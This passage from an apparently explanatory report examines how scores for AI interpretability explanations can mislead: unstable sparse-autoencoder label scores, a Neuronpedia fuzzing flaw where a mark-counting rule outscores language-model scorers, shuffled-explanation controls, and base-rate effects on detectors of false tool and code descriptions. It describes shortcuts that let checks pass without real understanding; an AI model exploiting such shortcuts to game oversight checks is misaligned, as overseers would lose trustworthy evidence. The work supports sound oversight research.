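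The restriction still allowed some learning, because the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. When the researchers instead froze the random weights that determine when each feature activates, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

In a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction can therefore hide the loss of almost every rare feature. Researchers who present a label's score as evidence of what a model learned should also report the score for a randomized version of the model.

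### How much scores depend on the test settings

A label's score also depends on choices that should make little difference. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied the text collection, the random selection of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. In both models studied, these choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. The researchers measured stability with the *intraclass correlation*:

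ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance in a feature's own score when the settings change. An ICC near 1 means features keep their relative scores, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise.

With a new random selection of examples, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.07–0.18 for detection scores and about zero for simulation scores. Paraphrasing the labels had little effect on detection and simulation scores (ICC 0.82–0.93) but changed fuzzing scores greatly (ICC 0.24–0.27), so the researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Average scores were much steadier. For one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

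An average score over hundreds of features may be informative even if the individual scores are not. An overseer deciding whether to trust a particular label should test it on several selections of examples. But similar scores across selections don't show that the score is right, because every selection may contain the same flaw.

### A rule that counts marks

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes such a flaw in fuzzing tests. Its author, Xupeng Chen, examined 1,001 tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't. The scorer has to decide whether the marked tokens in each text fit the explanation, but the program that builds the tests places the marks differently in the two groups:

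- In an activating text, it marks every token with at least 30% of that text's highest activation.
- In a non-activating text, it marks a fixed number of tokens, n. To choose n, it counts the tokens with any activation in each activating text, takes the average and rounds up.

Weakly active tokens increase n but aren't marked in the activating texts. The non-activating texts therefore have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9). In one test, every activating text had one mark and every non-activating text had two.

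Chen's rule classifies the marked tokens as fitting the explanation unless the text has exactly n marks. It uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had originally scored the tests.

The comparison favors the rule in one way, because Chen had to supply n. Another version needs only the marks in the whole test, and outputs "yes" for every text with fewer marks than the text with the most. Chen found this version after seeing the data, then tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On Gemma 2 2B, with only 27 tests, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

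The position of the marks also revealed which texts activated the feature. The stored texts are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in activating texts. For non-activating texts, the program reused the same random seed and almost never marked that token. A rule that checked only the ninth token scored 0.979. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, but a fixed version of the original program produced the same marks and the stored order of the texts.

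None of this proves that the language models used these shortcuts. If they had been counting marks, they should have rejected more of the 613 activating texts that happened to have exactly n marks, but neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B did. Gemini did accept activating texts less often when the middle token had no mark, although those texts may have been harder. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both groups had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance (0.499), while Llama's changed by only 0.001.

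Published rankings of features may still be right, because a shortcut that works equally well for every feature can make all the scores uninformative without changing their order. Chen compared scores for 49 features on the stored texts and on new texts without the position clue, and their rank correlation was 0.73. Chen didn't find that the shortcut had changed the ranking, but the test for this was weak. When Chen added a position clue for about half of the features in another dataset, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

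### Shuffled explanations

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score achieved by a rule that doesn't read the explanation. If S is that best score, a result counts as evidence about an explanation only if

score with the real explanation > S, and
score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S.

A shuffled explanation is one from a different feature. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition because 0.838 is less than 0.969.

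To find out whether any scorer could do better, Chen cut new texts so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, predicted each token's activation. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the real explanation, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. No rule that used the same position for every feature scored above 0.015, so Jev must have used what the explanations said.

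The shuffled control is still an easy test, because an explanation of another feature is usually completely wrong. A detector might reject "legal contracts" for the pet neuron but accept "animal". A good set of tests also needs explanations that are nearly right, such as those in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests with missing and extra labels.

Benchmarks for code could use similar controls. For example, language models wrote the false commit messages in CodeFuse-CommitEval, so a classifier given only the messages might recognize their style. If it scored as well as a detector given both message and edit, the detector's score would be weak evidence that it can compare them.

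### Base rates

A detector that does well on a balanced test may still produce mostly false alarms in practice. Let p be the share of explanations that are false (the *base rate*), R the recall, and F the share of true explanations that the detector wrongly flags. Then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The table shows the results for 1,000 explanations if R is 0.8 and F is 0.1.

| Base rate | False explanations flagged | True explanations flagged | Precision | Share of unflagged explanations that are false |
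|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 | 20 | 97% | 47% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1.7% | 13.6 | 98.3 | 12% | 0.4% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in every row, so an overseer can't use it to judge what share of flags are correct. The 10% rate is close to the share of MCP tools that Shi and colleagues' detector found inconsistent, and 1.7% is the share of AI-written pull requests that Gong and colleagues' score flagged. Both figures come from imperfect detectors, so the true rates may differ. In Lek and colleagues' study, about 80% of the claims from natural language autoencoders with standard training had no support in the text.

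At a base rate of 1.7%, F would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4% for half of the flags to be correct. To be 95% confident that F is below 1.4%, researchers would need to test the detector on about 220 true explanations, even if it raised no false alarms. At a base rate of 80%, nearly every flag is correct, but so many false explanations pass the check that passing is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

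An overseer can estimate the base rate of contradictory explanations by having someone carefully check a random sample. The sample has to include some explanations that the detector passed, because checking only the flagged ones measures the detector's precision but not its recall.

### When to prefer precision and when to prefer recall

Most detectors can catch more false explanations if the overseer accepts more false alarms. Precision should usually come first when a flag has automatic consequences, such as blocking a tool or rewriting its description, because each false alarm blocks a useful tool or risks replacing a true description with a false one. Precision also matters when developers can ignore the flags, since they may stop reading them if seven out of eight are wrong.

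Recall should take priority over precision when a missed error could do serious harm and a person can check the flags. At 12% precision, the person has to check about eight flagged explanations to find a false one, which takes about two hours if each check takes 15 minutes. That is worth doing to discover that a trading tool submits orders without approval, contrary to its description, but probably not to find an outdated comment on a minor function. An auditor who relies on an explanation to decide whether a model is safe to release should also favor recall, because an unflagged false explanation could lead directly to the wrong decision.

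An overseer can sometimes run a high-recall detector first, then run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If both have the error rates in the table and make mistakes independently, precision at a base rate of 1.7% rises from 12% to 53%, while recall falls from 80% to 64%. Two language models that read the same evidence are likely to share some mistakes, so a better second check would use different evidence. For example, if the first detector reads the artifact's description, the second could run the artifact.
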